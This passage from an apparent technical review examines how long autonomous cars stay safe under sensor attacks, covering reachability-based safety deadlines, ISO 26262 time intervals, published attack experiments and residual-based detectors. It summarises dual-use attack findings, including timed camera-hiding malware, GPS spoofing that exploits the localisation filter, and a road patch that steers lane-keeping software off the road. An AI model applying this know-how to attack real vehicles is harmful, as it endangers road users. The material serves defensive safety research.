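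In the lane example, uncertainty about the starting position and disturbances such as wind both shorten the safe time. Suppose the car's sideways position was known to within 0.1 metres when the attack began, and that wind and the slope of the road can push the car by up to 0.05 metres per second on top of the 0.3 from the attack. The set of possible positions then reaches the lane line after 2.1 seconds instead of 2.8. If the starting position was known only to within 0.3 metres, the time falls to 1.6 seconds. Nobody could calculate a safe time without a trusted starting position, because the set would include positions outside the lane from the beginning. The same is true without a limit on the disturbance, because the set would include those positions an instant later.

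### Computing the safety deadline

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (2020), a different team from the one behind the survey of sensor attacks, use reachability to compute the safety deadline while the system is running. The calculation starts when a detector raises the alarm. It discards every reading since the attack began, goes back to the last trusted state and works forward from there in short control steps, using a linear model:

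x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k+1)

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the state, such as position and speed, and u is the command to the motors or steering. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes the effect of the command. The system recorded its commands during the attack, so it can estimate the resulting state without using the sensors.

No model is exact, so the method assumes that the true state after each step lies within a small distance ε of the prediction. The set of possible states therefore grows with each step. The calculation continues past the alarm, assuming that the commands either drop to zero or stay at their latest value. The safety deadline is the last step before any possible state is unsafe. It is deliberately early, since the true state may still be safe after that step.

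How fast the set grows depends on the system as well as on ε. After k steps, the error is at most

ε × (1 + |A| + |A|² + … + |A|^(k−1))

where |A| measures how much a single step can enlarge an error that already exists. Take an ε of 1 centimetre and 50 steps of 20 milliseconds, which make one second. If |A| is 0.9, old errors fade and the total stays below 10 centimetres. If |A| is exactly 1, it reaches 50 centimetres. At 1.05 it exceeds 2 metres, more than the width of the car in the lane example. This is why Zhang, Chen and colleagues use the linear model only for the short period of a recovery.

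Their vehicle test simulates a car that turns by driving its wheels at different speeds. The state is a single number, the speed difference between the wheels, and the test counts anything beyond 2.75 metres per second as unsafe. The controller acts every 20 milliseconds. The false data started at 4 seconds and the alarm came at 5.6. The remaining time depended on the type of attack:

| False data | Time from start to alarm | Safety deadline after the alarm |
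|---|---|---|
| Readings shifted by 1.5 m/s | 1.6 s | 3 steps (60 ms) |
| Readings 1 second late | 1.6 s | 4 steps (80 ms) |
| Old readings replayed | 1.6 s | 5 steps (100 ms) |

The attack had used up nearly all the available time before it was detected. Computing the deadline and the recovery commands took less than a millisecond, so computing speed was not the limiting factor. For a simulated drone with 12 state variables, it took about 11 milliseconds, which is over half a control step. These deadlines don't apply to real cars, because the researchers chose the detection time and the test had no road or traffic. The model was also unrealistically accurate. For the late readings, it narrowed the speed difference to a range of about a millionth of a metre per second after 1.6 seconds without trustworthy sensors.

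The guarantee holds only if the recovery starts as soon as the alarm sounds, the model is as accurate as ε implies, and the system has a good estimate of when the attack began. That last condition is hard to meet, and the estimate is likely to be too late when the error grows slowly. If the attack began before the estimated time, the "trusted" state is already wrong, and so is everything calculated from it.

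As in the lorry example, the unsafe set must include collisions and every state from which the car can no longer stop in time to avoid one. Otherwise, the calculated deadline will be too late.

Sometimes the deadline has already passed when the alarm sounds, and the method can't recover the car. Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Safety of Cyber-Physical Systems in Real Time*, notes that the time between detection and unsafe conditions can be very short and that safety conditions change rapidly with the context. A lorry pulling in ahead of the car, for example, could shorten the deadline from one control step to the next, so a deadline calculated at the factory is not enough.

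Industrial plants have the same problem. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, found that in attacks on test versions of such plants, 72% of those caught by one detector and 80% of those caught by another were caught too late for the plant to recover. The share depends heavily on how the attacks are chosen. Only 7% and 8% of the attacks generated by two older tools, which do not look for this weakness, were caught too late. These percentages don't describe cars, but they show why a detector's success rate is a poor measure of safety unless it is reported with how much time is left to recover when the alarm sounds.

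### Assuming a maximum attack length

The deadline calculation needs an alarm to detect the attack. Another approach plans for an undetected attack by assuming a maximum duration. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (Ghafouri and Koutsoukos, 2016) applies this approach to a central controller that tells cars when they may cross a junction, and sets the maximum to the longest time a single car could take to cross.

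Suppose no attack lasts longer than two seconds. A reading from two seconds ago and a reading from now cannot both be false. Say the older reading put a car 30 metres short of the junction, and the car drives at 8 to 12 metres per second. If that reading was true, the car is now 6 to 14 metres short. If the new reading puts it 25 metres short, the controller has to allow for either reading being true and keep crossing traffic out of the way of a car that may be much closer than the new reading indicates.

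This protects against false data without anyone having to identify it, but it slows traffic. The more uncertainty the controller has to allow for, the more often it must hold cars back. Cars it does not control add uncertainty, and so does a looser detector threshold, which can let larger errors go unnoticed. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos must also assume that each car's first reading is genuine. They argue that the junction could detect approaching cars by other means, but accept that without this assumption an attacker could add nonexistent cars or hide real ones.

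The argument about the two readings fails if attacks can repeat, because one short attack could falsify the older reading and another the newer one, with correct data in between.

### Repeated attacks with pauses

A car that stays safe during one short attack may not stay safe during a series of them. In the lane example, a one-second attack moves the car 0.3 metres sideways. Suppose the car steers back at 0.2 metres per second once its data are correct again. If the pauses between attacks also last one second, the car ends each cycle 0.1 metres further out and crosses the line during the seventh attack. If each pause lasts at least 1.5 seconds, the car has time to return to its starting position before the next attack, so the attacks never push it out of the lane, however many there are.

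The longer each attack lasts, the closer to the centre of the lane the car must start. With one-second attacks and long enough pauses between them, the car is safe if it starts no more than 0.55 metres off-centre. With two-second attacks, the limit is 0.25 metres. With three-second attacks, even a car that starts in the centre leaves the lane.

*Quantifying impact on safety from cyber-attacks on cyber-physical systems* (Vlahakis, Provan and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general method. It assumes that each attack lasts at most a set number of steps and is followed by at least a set number of attack-free steps. The safe set contains every starting state from which no sequence of such attacks can make the system unsafe. To find it, the method starts with all the states that satisfy the safety condition and removes those from which an attack could break the condition in one step. It then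 removes the states from which an attack could reach the ones already removed, and repeats this until there are none left to remove.

In a test of the method on two simulated, connected liquid tanks, with attacks small enough to stay hidden from the detector, the safe set shrank as the maximum attack length grew. In some cases it became empty, meaning no starting state was safe against every permitted attack sequence. Measuring the level in the second tank instead of the first kept the set from becoming empty.

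This result means that an attack limit for a car must state both how long an attack can last, such as one second, and how long the pause after it must be. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, the study of linked temperature controllers described earlier, adds that the required pause depends partly on the design, since a better controller for normal operation can shorten it. No controller can make an attacker wait that long, so something else has to limit the attacks, such as how long the car stays within range of a roadside device.

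### Small errors that can last for ever

Some attacks can run indefinitely without making the car unsafe, because the error they cause stays smaller than the car's safety margin. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h that must start braking at least 40 metres before an obstacle and normally starts at 60 metres. If an attack shifts the measured distance by up to 10 metres, the car still starts braking at least 50 metres before the obstacle.

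They prove a similar result for a formal model of a car approaching an obstacle. The controller decides once a second whether to accelerate or brake, either way at 1 metre per second squared. It may accelerate only if the car could still stop in time after accelerating for a full second. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and the rule allows acceleration only when the obstacle is more than 71 metres away. The car never hits the obstacle if its readings are correct, but the rule leaves no margin for errors in them.

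Now suppose the speed reading can be wrong by up to 1 metre per second. If the car is doing 10 metres per second and the sensor shows 9, the rule allows acceleration at any distance over 59.5 metres. A car 60 metres from the obstacle would speed up to 11 metres per second and be 49.5 metres away at its next decision. It would then need 60.5 metres to stop, so a single wrong decision would make a collision unavoidable.

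A second controller adds 2 metres per second to the measured speed before it applies the rule. With the same false reading, it lets the car accelerate only when the obstacle is more than 83.5 metres away, which is more than the 71 metres the car needs. If the car also starts with a larger gap, it always stops at least 2 metres short of the obstacle with correct data and at least half a metre short under attack. Xiang and colleagues express this as a loss of at most 75% of the safety margin, and a proof-checking program confirmed the underlying formula. The drawback is that the second controller is more cautious than necessary when the reading is correct. At a correctly measured 10 metres per second, it stops accelerating 97 metres from the obstacle instead of 71.

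This is the strongest kind of guarantee in this field because it holds for any duration and timing, but it applies only to errors with a known limit. Here the distance reading is correct and only the speed reading is false. When a removal attack makes a pedestrian 40 metres away disappear from the data, the distance to the nearest obstacle is wrong by far more than a metre or two, and no reasonable margin covers the error.

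### The car industry's time limit

Carmakers already use a similar quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262 defines it as the minimum time from when a fault occurs in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). To reach a safe state in time, the car's detection time plus its reaction time must be shorter than that interval, as *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains. The lane calculation has the same structure, with 2.8 seconds in place of the interval.

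*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) lists intervals for a BMW system with two separate channels, each able to drive the car. After a failure, the system has 200 milliseconds to activate a working fallback, and the same to begin slowing down. A car at 110 km/h travels about 6 metres in that time. The 200-millisecond limit is much shorter than 2.8 seconds, probably because it covers the loss of a whole driving channel rather than a slow drift. For some goals, such as not leaving the planned path, the interval is zero, so the design has to prevent the problem.

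Setting the interval is less exact than these figures suggest. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (Jones et al., 2019) says that ISO 26262 requires the interval but gives very little guidance on how to determine it. Engineers can record when they introduce a fault in a test, but according to the paper, they still judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. The paper proposes a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed, visibility and road conditions. The interval is then the shortest time, across recorded and simulated situations, that a given malfunction takes to push the score over a threshold.

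The interval is a minimum, so it should already cover a fault that happens at a bad moment. But engineers specify the fault in advance, such as a sensor that stops sending data, and measure how long it takes to become dangerous. An attacker can choose an error the engineers did not specify, keep it small enough to delay the alarm, or repeat it before the car has recovered. A lidar that receives false laser pulses, like a lidar in fog, may also have no fault as the standard defines it.

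The standard's treatment of likelihood doesn't suit attacks either. It rates risk partly by probability, and Schmid and colleagues kept their analysis manageable by checking only the combinations of failures that the standard requires. That makes sense for accidental failures but not for attacks, because an attacker can cause two failures at once. A fault-tolerant time interval is therefore useful evidence of how quickly the car responds to a known failure, but it doesn't show how long the car can tolerate an attack.

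### Why the guarantees weaken on real roads

A linear model describes a car well in gentle driving but less well near the limit of tyre grip, where turning the wheel further produces little extra cornering force. An emergency manoeuvre is likely to take the car there. Engineers can allow for this with a larger ε, but the set of possible states then grows faster and the deadline comes sooner, possibly too soon for any response to meet. If they keep ε small, the calculated deadline is later, but the car may become unsafe before it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest using models that change over time to follow the car's real motion more closely.

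Assuming how other road users will move poses a similar dilemma. Musau and colleagues tested reachability on a one-tenth-scale racing car. A simpler safety controller took over whenever the set of places the car could reach overlapped with an obstacle or with the places another car could reach. To keep the sets small, they assumed the other car would hold its speed and direction for a short time. Real drivers don't always do that, but a calculation that allowed for everything they could physically do might find danger so often in ordinary traffic that the car would hardly move.

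Learned perception is the hardest part to include in these calculations. The calculations for motion depend on a known limit to the error at each step, and nobody has a comparable limit for a large neural network that detects pedestrians. Musau and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most formal methods could not handle networks of the size then in use. They avoided the problem by not analysing the driving software and checking only where its commands would take the car.

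The calculation works if the list of obstacles is right. If an attack removes a pedestrian from the data, the pedestrian also disappears from the unsafe set, and the calculation misses the danger, however accurately it models the car's motion. Lane drift is easier to handle, because a stored map can supply the edges of the lane. For a hidden obstacle, the simple stopping formula may work better, because the designer can assume there is an obstacle just beyond the range of trustworthy sensing and set a speed that lets the car stop in time.

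## How quickly attacks caused harm in experiments

The calculations so far use assumed speeds, distances and delays. Experiments can measure how long a car running actual driving software took to get into danger. Their results are easy to misread because some studies report how long the attack was active, some report how long the car took to become unsafe, and many report only whether it hit something. In the lorry example, the attack was active for about 1.25 seconds, and the car took about 1.75 seconds to become unsafe and about 3 seconds to crash.

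### Brief lidar errors on a motorway

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested how two common safety functions respond when lidar detections appear and disappear. Adaptive cruise control kept the simulated car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking activated when the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed, fell below 1.2 seconds. The team ran six driving scenes 120 times each with normal perception, then inserted errors into the list of detected objects and ran the scenes again.

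On the motorway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's list of detected objects for more than 0.4 seconds, compared with none under normal perception. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared on the list, because the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

Phantom objects needed even less time to affect the car. They triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs, and in nearly three quarters of those the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The car hit nothing, but sudden braking on a motorway can cause a collision from behind. When the lidar steadily overestimated distances by 20%, the car braked half a second late on average.

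Flicker, where detections alternate from frame to frame, had the most effect in scenes where another car cut in. It made the self-driving car switch repeatedly between braking and accelerating in 61.2% of those runs, even when each error was small.

These results depend heavily on the tracker. At ten frames per second, the tracker in the earlier example would have kept tracking a vehicle through four missed frames and discarded a phantom that appeared in only one or two. Ganiuly and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added safeguards. Requiring three consecutive detections before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7%. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced the motorway collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs, but trips took 6.8% longer.

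The exact percentages call for some caution. The paper names neither the simulator nor the car's speed, and it doesn't give the longest disappearance, so collisions may not begin at 0.4 seconds. It also reports that the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds with normal perception, which is hard to reconcile with the emergency brake, set to act below 1.2 seconds, coming on in 6.1% of those runs.

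### Errors that flicker and errors that last

Nascimento and colleagues also compared brief errors with lasting ones in their junction experiment, which used the driving simulator OpenDS and crossing cars that reached 54 km/h. About 1% of the 8,695 runs without an injected error ended in a collision, and injecting errors tripled the odds of one.

For intermittent errors, the software chose at random in every control cycle whether to introduce an error. A cycle lasted 14.5 milliseconds on average, so an error could end almost immediately. For permanent errors, it chose once at the start of the run, and any error lasted until the end. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.3 and permanent errors by 3.9. Across both types, errors with a probability of 1% or 5% made no measurable difference to the odds, while a probability of 50% multiplied them by 8.5.

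The figure for permanent errors understates the danger. The five probabilities average about 18%, so more than four fifths of the "permanent" runs must have had no error. If those runs were as safe as the ones without injection, perhaps one in five of the runs with a lasting error ended in a collision.

The same arithmetic makes another result doubtful. The smallest gap between the car and the crossing traffic averaged 8.62 metres without injected errors and 1.73 metres less in the "permanent" runs. If only 18% of the "permanent" runs contained an error, the gap in that 18% would have had to shrink by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the whole gap. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. The collision odds seem more reliable because they stayed near the normal level when errors were rare. The study recorded collisions and distances, so it supports the view that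 lasting errors are worse but doesn't show how long a car can stay safe.

### Perception that runs three seconds behind

An attack can also slow down the software that interprets sensor data while the sensors themselves keep working. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, written in 2023 and posted in 2025, tested this in the CARLA driving simulator. The camera detector normally took between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds per image. Under attack it averaged 3.2 seconds, so in 40 seconds of driving it processed about 12 images instead of 400.

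All 40 car-following runs under attack ended in a collision, and none did without the attack. In a second scene, the car drove through a red light. Its controller could predict other vehicles' movements to make up for old data, but such predictions usually extend only about 2 seconds ahead. At 50 km/h, a car travels 44 metres in 3.2 seconds, nearly twice the distance it needs to stop.

The attack delayed every image, and each run lasted 30 to 40 seconds, so the test doesn't show how few delayed images would have been enough to cause a collision. The paper also describes no fallback that would stop the car when results were seconds overdue, though a simple timer might have prevented many of the collisions.

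The risk also depends on the detector. The one used here, Pix2Seq, describes each image as a string of symbols and continues until it produces an end symbol, so an attack can make it run longer. A detector that processes each image in one pass doesn't have this weakness, but attacks can slow other designs too. The paper cites an earlier attack that increased a lidar detector's response time by more than 3,000%.

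### Seven attacks in one simulator

*Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) compared seven attacks in CARLA over more than 160 runs. A single neural network drove the car, using an ordinary camera and a depth camera that measures the distance to each point in the image. Six of the attacks corrupted or delayed sensor data, and the seventh altered the steering commands directly.

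Noise that replaced 80% of the ordinary camera's pixels did the most visible harm. The car wandered across lanes, though in some runs it still reached its destination. In one run it left its path and hit a fence. In another it hit a traffic light, found its route again and then crashed a second time with the defences switched on. Filtering the images helped little, and the car still drifted from its path by 30% to 45%. The defence against false satellite positions worked much better. The software checked the positions against the inertial sensors and avoided every wrong course correction.

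The study is less useful for ranking the seven attacks. The lidar and an experimental motion-sensing camera collected research data but played no part in the driving, yet the results include needless braking for phantom objects in the lidar data. The attack meant to deprive the car of data limited the sensors to 20 updates per second, but they delivered only 10. A separate detector recognised over 95% of the attacks on camera images, but noise in four out of five pixels is easy to spot. The results describe paths and crashes, so they don't show how quickly the attacks caused harm.

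### RoboTack: when to attack matters more than how long

The older experiments provide more information about duration. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020), malware called RoboTack altered the camera images reaching Apollo, Baidu's driving system, in the LGSVL simulator. The malware determined when the attack began and how long it lasted. The car usually travelled at 45 km/h. It also had lidar, satellite positioning and inertial sensors, which the malware did not alter. The simulator could not supply Apollo with radar data.

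The camera delivered 15 images per second, so the number of altered images gives the length of each attack. The table compares RoboTack with attacks of the same kind that began at a random moment in the same scene.

| What the attack made the car perceive | Median length | Runs | Accidents, RoboTack | Accidents, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crossing pedestrian disappears | 0.9 s | 144 | 82.6% | 10.4% |
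| A crossing pedestrian moves out of the way | 2.1 s | 138 | 84.1% | 3.5% |
| The vehicle ahead disappears | 3.2 s | 101 | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| The vehicle ahead leaves the lane | 4.3 s | 185 | 17.3% | 2.8% |

The randomly timed attacks lasted between 1 and 5.7 seconds, all longer than the typical 0.9-second attack that hid the pedestrian. Most still did no harm, because they happened when the car had more room than it needed.

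In the same scenes, good timing nearly tripled the share of runs with emergency braking, from 27% to 75%, and raised the share with accidents about tenfold, from 5.1% to 52.6%. The paper also reports 33 times as much emergency braking as with random attacks, but that comparison exaggerates the effect of timing because the random attacks also chose their target at random and took place in different traffic.

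Jha and colleagues counted an accident whenever the car had less than 4 metres left beyond the distance it needed for a comfortable stop, because LGSVL stopped the simulation when objects came closer than 4 metres. Harder braking might have prevented a collision in some of these cases, so the percentages measure how often the car became unsafe by this definition, not how often it hit somebody.

Pedestrians were easier to hide than vehicles because Apollo's lidar detector missed them at longer distances. When only the camera detected a pedestrian, the fusion software delayed adding the person to the car's model of its surroundings. The lidar detector recognised vehicles at the same distance, so the malware had to alter the images for much longer to hide them.

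By contrast, a later study of Apollo, *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), found that tampering with the camera alone had little effect on safety, because fusion relied mostly on the lidar for three-dimensional positions. When the researchers altered the lidar data of a simulated Apollo car that also had a camera, the car braked hard for an object that wasn't there in one test and drove into a stopped car in another.

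The two studies gave the attacker different knowledge, which may explain the difference. RoboTack's designers assumed the attacker had access to Apollo's source code, and they used a neural network to choose moments when the distance, speed and acceleration made an accident likely. Hallyburton and colleagues assumed the attacker could see only one sensor's data. They also reduced safety-critical incidents to below 5% by changing the fusion software to compare three-dimensional positions estimated separately from camera and lidar, although the software could still miss real objects.

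### Leaving the road after a false position

An attack on localisation can take much longer to cause harm. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested FusionRipper, an attack that uses false satellite signals, against Apollo's position fusion. This system combines satellite, lidar and inertial data and is normally accurate to about 5 centimetres.

Sensor fusion usually kept the position error small. Even when the researchers looked for the strongest possible attack, 71% of the results shifted the car's estimated position by less than half a metre. The shift must exceed 0.9 metres to send the car off the road, and reach 2.4 metres to put it in the opposite lane.

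The remaining cases exposed a weakness in how the filter combines measurements. It weights each measurement according to the uncertainty of both the measurement and the filter's current position estimate, and it rejects measurements that lie too far from that estimate. When noise has made the estimate uncertain, a false satellite reading can pull the estimate towards itself. The correct lidar position is then far from the estimate, so the filter starts to reject it and the error grows exponentially.

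In six recorded drives, attacks that could last up to two minutes produced an error big enough to leave the road at least 97% of the time, and one big enough to reach the opposite lane at least 91.3% of the time. Errors of either size took less than 35 seconds on average to develop. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 500 metres in 35 seconds, and the attacker's vehicle would have to stay close behind it. Much of that time probably passes before the error starts to grow, because the filter is vulnerable only now and then.

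Those success rates use the best attack settings for each drive, which an attacker would not know in advance. With settings chosen beforehand, the rates fell to 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for reaching the opposite lane. No car moved during these tests, but allowing for how steering would change the measurements shifted the success rates by less than 4%.

FusionRipper defeated a filter that already used inertial data and rejected outliers. The simple inertial check in the 2025 CARLA comparison dealt with a large gap between the true and reported positions, so its result doesn't show whether newer cars resist FusionRipper.

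### Leaving the lane in under a second

An attack can make a car leave its lane far faster when the car steers using one camera. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tested a printed patch that looks like a dirty road repair against OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system on sale to the public, with the car travelling at the speed limit. In 80 scenes taken from real drives, the attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases, and the car left its lane in 0.9 seconds or less on average. An early version of the work, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), had reported lane departures in as little as 1.3 seconds.

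OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn, so at 72 km/h one misleading image moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next image arrives. The car has to drift nearly a thousand times as far to leave its lane, even on a local road. It can drift that far because the patch keeps misleading the software as each steering movement changes what the camera sees.

The researchers compared the result with 2.5 seconds, a common figure for a driver's average reaction time. Even an attentive driver would typically respond too late. In simulation, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming lorry every time. The team also fed a recorded trace of the attack into a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all 10 trials even though its automatic emergency braking was on. Those trials tested how a real car responds to the false steering, but not whether its camera would have misread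 a patch on the road.

The result applies less well to driverless cars. Shen and colleagues point out that a highly automated car relies on localisation to tell whether it is leaving the road, so a patch that makes the painted lines appear to bend would not be enough by itself to drive it off the road. Such a patch still endangers cars with assistance systems that follow those lines with a camera.

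*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) also tested attacks on OpenPilot, but these changed the accelerator, brake and steering commands rather than sensor data. The study is useful here because it measures time to hazard, where a hazard is a breach of a safety condition, such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. This measure distinguishes becoming unsafe from crashing. The study also defines danger by context. One of its conditions uses headway time, the gap ahead divided by the car's speed. A 20-metre gap is 2 seconds of headway at 36 km/h but 1 second at 72 km/h, so the same burst of acceleration is more dangerous at the higher speed.

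### The times side by side

A dash marks a figure missing from the main results. The outcomes include collision counts where the studies recorded them, but none of the main results is a time to impact.

| Experiment | Attack or error active | Time until unsafe | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead hidden, Ganiuly and colleagues | More than 0.4 s | – | 27.3% of motorway runs collided | No collisions with normal perception |
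| Phantom obstacle, Ganiuly and colleagues | Usually under 0.3 s when it caused braking | – | Emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs | 6.1% across all scenes with normal perception |
| False data at a junction, Nascimento and colleagues | From 14.5 ms to the whole run | – | Odds of a collision tripled | About 1% of runs collided without injected errors |
| Slowed perception, *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* | Whole run, 30–40 s | – | All 40 runs collided | No collisions without the attack |
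| Pedestrian hidden, Jha and colleagues | 0.9 s (median) | – | Margin under 4 m in 82.6% of runs | 10.4% with random timing |
| Vehicle ahead hidden, Jha and colleagues | 3.2 s (median) | – | Margin under 4 m in 31.7% of runs | 4.4% with random timing |
| False satellite position, Shen and colleagues | Up to 2 minutes | Under 35 s on average | Error large enough to leave the road in at least 97% of attempts | 84.2% with settings chosen beforehand |
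| Patch on the road, Sato and colleagues | – | 0.9 s or less on average | Car left its lane in at least 97.5% of cases | Average driver reaction time is 2.5 s |

The two figures of 0.9 seconds measure different things. The RoboTack attack lasted 0.9 seconds, and the danger could develop after it ended. In the road patch attack, the car took 0.9 seconds to leave its lane.

### Why these are not safe limits

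An attack that causes harm sets an upper limit on the tolerable duration. If 0.9 seconds of false images can leave a car too close to a pedestrian, the tolerable duration in that scene is shorter than 0.9 seconds. The result doesn't set a lower limit, because a shorter attack might also have caused harm. Longer attacks that did no harm don't set one either, since they may have come at a safe moment. To find the tolerable duration, researchers would have to vary both the length and the starting moment of the attack, and look for the longest duration that never makes the car unsafe, whenever the attack starts.

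Whether an attack causes a crash can depend on which other sensors the car is using. In *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021), Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 25 km/h towards a pedestrian who stepped out from behind parked vehicles. With its radar jammed and no other sensor in use, the car detected the pedestrian only at the last moment and hit them. When the software also used the camera, the car stopped in time under the same attack.

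The car also crashed less often when its tracker confirmed an object after two detections in a row than when it waited for nine out of twelve, but with the two-detection setting it sometimes braked too early. The time an attack takes to cause harm with one set of sensors and one tracker may therefore be a poor guide for another car.

Several of the attacks also relied on knowledge or access that a stranger at the roadside would not have. RoboTack needed access to the camera feed inside the car and to the source code. The attack that slowed perception assumed complete knowledge of the detection network, and the road-patch attack assumed the attacker could study an identical driver-assistance system. These assumptions suit a worst-case test, but they make the success rates a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed in traffic.

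Most of the experiments did not use real sensors. Nascimento et al. and Ganiuly et al. changed the list of objects after detection, so they did not test whether the attack would fool a detector. The lidar test at 60 km/h used real equipment, but a person was driving.

None of these experiments measured a tolerable attack duration on a production driverless car. FusionRipper targeted the localisation software of a system that already carried taxi passengers in China, but was tested only on recorded drives. RoboTack was tested with Apollo responding to the false data, but only in a simulator. The road-patch study used production software and a real car, but the software was a Level 2 system.

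## Detecting a failed or attacked sensor in time

A car can respond to bad sensor data only after its software detects that the data are bad. In the lane example, where a false position moves the car sideways at 0.3 metres per second, the alarm has to come within about 2.2 seconds, so a detector that takes 3 seconds is too slow even if it catches every attack. A detector that takes half a second but gives a false alarm every minute would be little better, because the car would keep slowing down or stopping in normal traffic.

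### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it tests | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | The sensor's own temperature, power, timing and data quality | A dead sensor, dropped frames, a dirty lens | False data from a sensor that seems healthy |
| Comparison between sensors | Whether two sensors report the same objects or position | An object that is false or missing in one sensor's data | Errors that affect both sensors |
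| Comparison with predicted motion | Whether a reading fits the car's earlier motion and its own commands | Sudden jumps, frozen or replayed data | Errors that grow slowly |
| Monitor for unfamiliar scenes | Whether the scene resembles the training data | Unusual objects, or familiar ones in unusual positions | False data that look ordinary |

A timer that raises an alarm when results are overdue is also a self-check. It doesn't detect old data with a new time stamp, as in the Autoware simulation. Comparing the data with the car's predicted motion can reveal that kind of attack. If the car is turning but the lidar scans show it driving straight, the scans can't be current.

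### The residual

The residual is the measured value minus the predicted value. Suppose a car is approaching a parked lorry at 20 metres per second, and its lidar measures a distance of 50 metres. The predicted distance a tenth of a second later is 48 metres. If the lidar then measures 48.3 metres, the residual is 0.3 metres, which may be ordinary noise. If it measures 58 metres, the residual is 10 metres, and something is wrong.

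The size of the residuals depends on how the prediction is calculated. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate it from the previous reading and the last command, with the same kind of linear model used for the safety deadline. A false jump of 10 metres produces one large residual followed by small ones, because the next prediction starts from the false reading. A drift of 0.3 metres per second, checked ten times a second, produces residuals of only 3 centimetres.

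Many detectors therefore add up residuals over time. The window-sum test adds the sizes of the latest residuals, ignoring their signs so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out:

S(t) = |r(t−W)| + … + |r(t−1)| + |r(t)|

Here r is the residual at each step and W sets the length of the window. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ, and each measured quantity has its own threshold. Other detectors use only the latest residual or, like the CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector, keep a running score over the whole history.

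The chi-squared test, which Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022) use in *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, compares each residual with its normal spread. For a single quantity, it is

g = (r₁/σ)² + (r₂/σ)² + … + (r_T/σ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the residual in normal operation and T is the number of residuals in the window. With several sensors, a matrix replaces σ and accounts for errors that tend to occur together. If the noise follows a normal distribution, g follows a known curve, the chi-squared distribution, so engineers can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate they choose. With ten residuals, g averages 10 and exceeds 23.2 in only 1% of checks.

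### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose the car in the lane example measures its sideways position ten times a second and compares it with a prediction from its wheel and inertial sensors, which the attack doesn't affect. The difference between the two, the residual, normally has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres because both contain random errors. The attack adds an error to the residual that grows by 0.3 metres per second. The alarm sounds the first time the residual exceeds the threshold.

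| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Typical detection delay | Chance of an alarm within 2.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 37 seconds | 1.4 s | Over 99% |
| 0.8 m | 26 minutes | 2.1 s | 69% |
| 1.0 m | 48 hours | 2.7 s | 14% |

None of these settings is acceptable. The lowest threshold interrupts every trip, and the highest usually gives the alarm too late.

If the car instead applies the chi-squared test to the last ten residuals, with a threshold that gives about the same false alarm rate as the 1-metre setting, the chance of an alarm in time rises from 14% to about 98%. This is because ten fairly large residuals in a row are much less likely to be a coincidence than one.

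That figure is optimistic because it assumes that each random error is independent of the last. On a real road, a row of parked lorries may hide the kerb and push the lidar's position estimate the same way for several seconds. The test then adds up these ordinary errors just as it would add up an attack. Engineers would have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which would reduce the gain. Inertial errors also accumulate, so the car can't keep comparing its position with the same starting point for ever.

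### Finding out which sensor is wrong

A large residual shows that a measurement and a prediction disagree, but the car must also identify which of its sensors it can still use. When two sensors disagree, the car needs a third to decide between them, as in the majority vote described earlier.

Xu and colleagues use a more general form of this vote. Their method searches for the smallest set of sensors that would have to be wrong to explain the recorded data. If the wheel sensors, inertial sensors and lidar agree on the car's motion but the satellite receiver doesn't, one wrong sensor is enough to explain the data, so the method identifies the receiver as wrong. This works only if the attacker corrupts few sensors. If three of the four gave consistent false data, the method would flag the only correct one.

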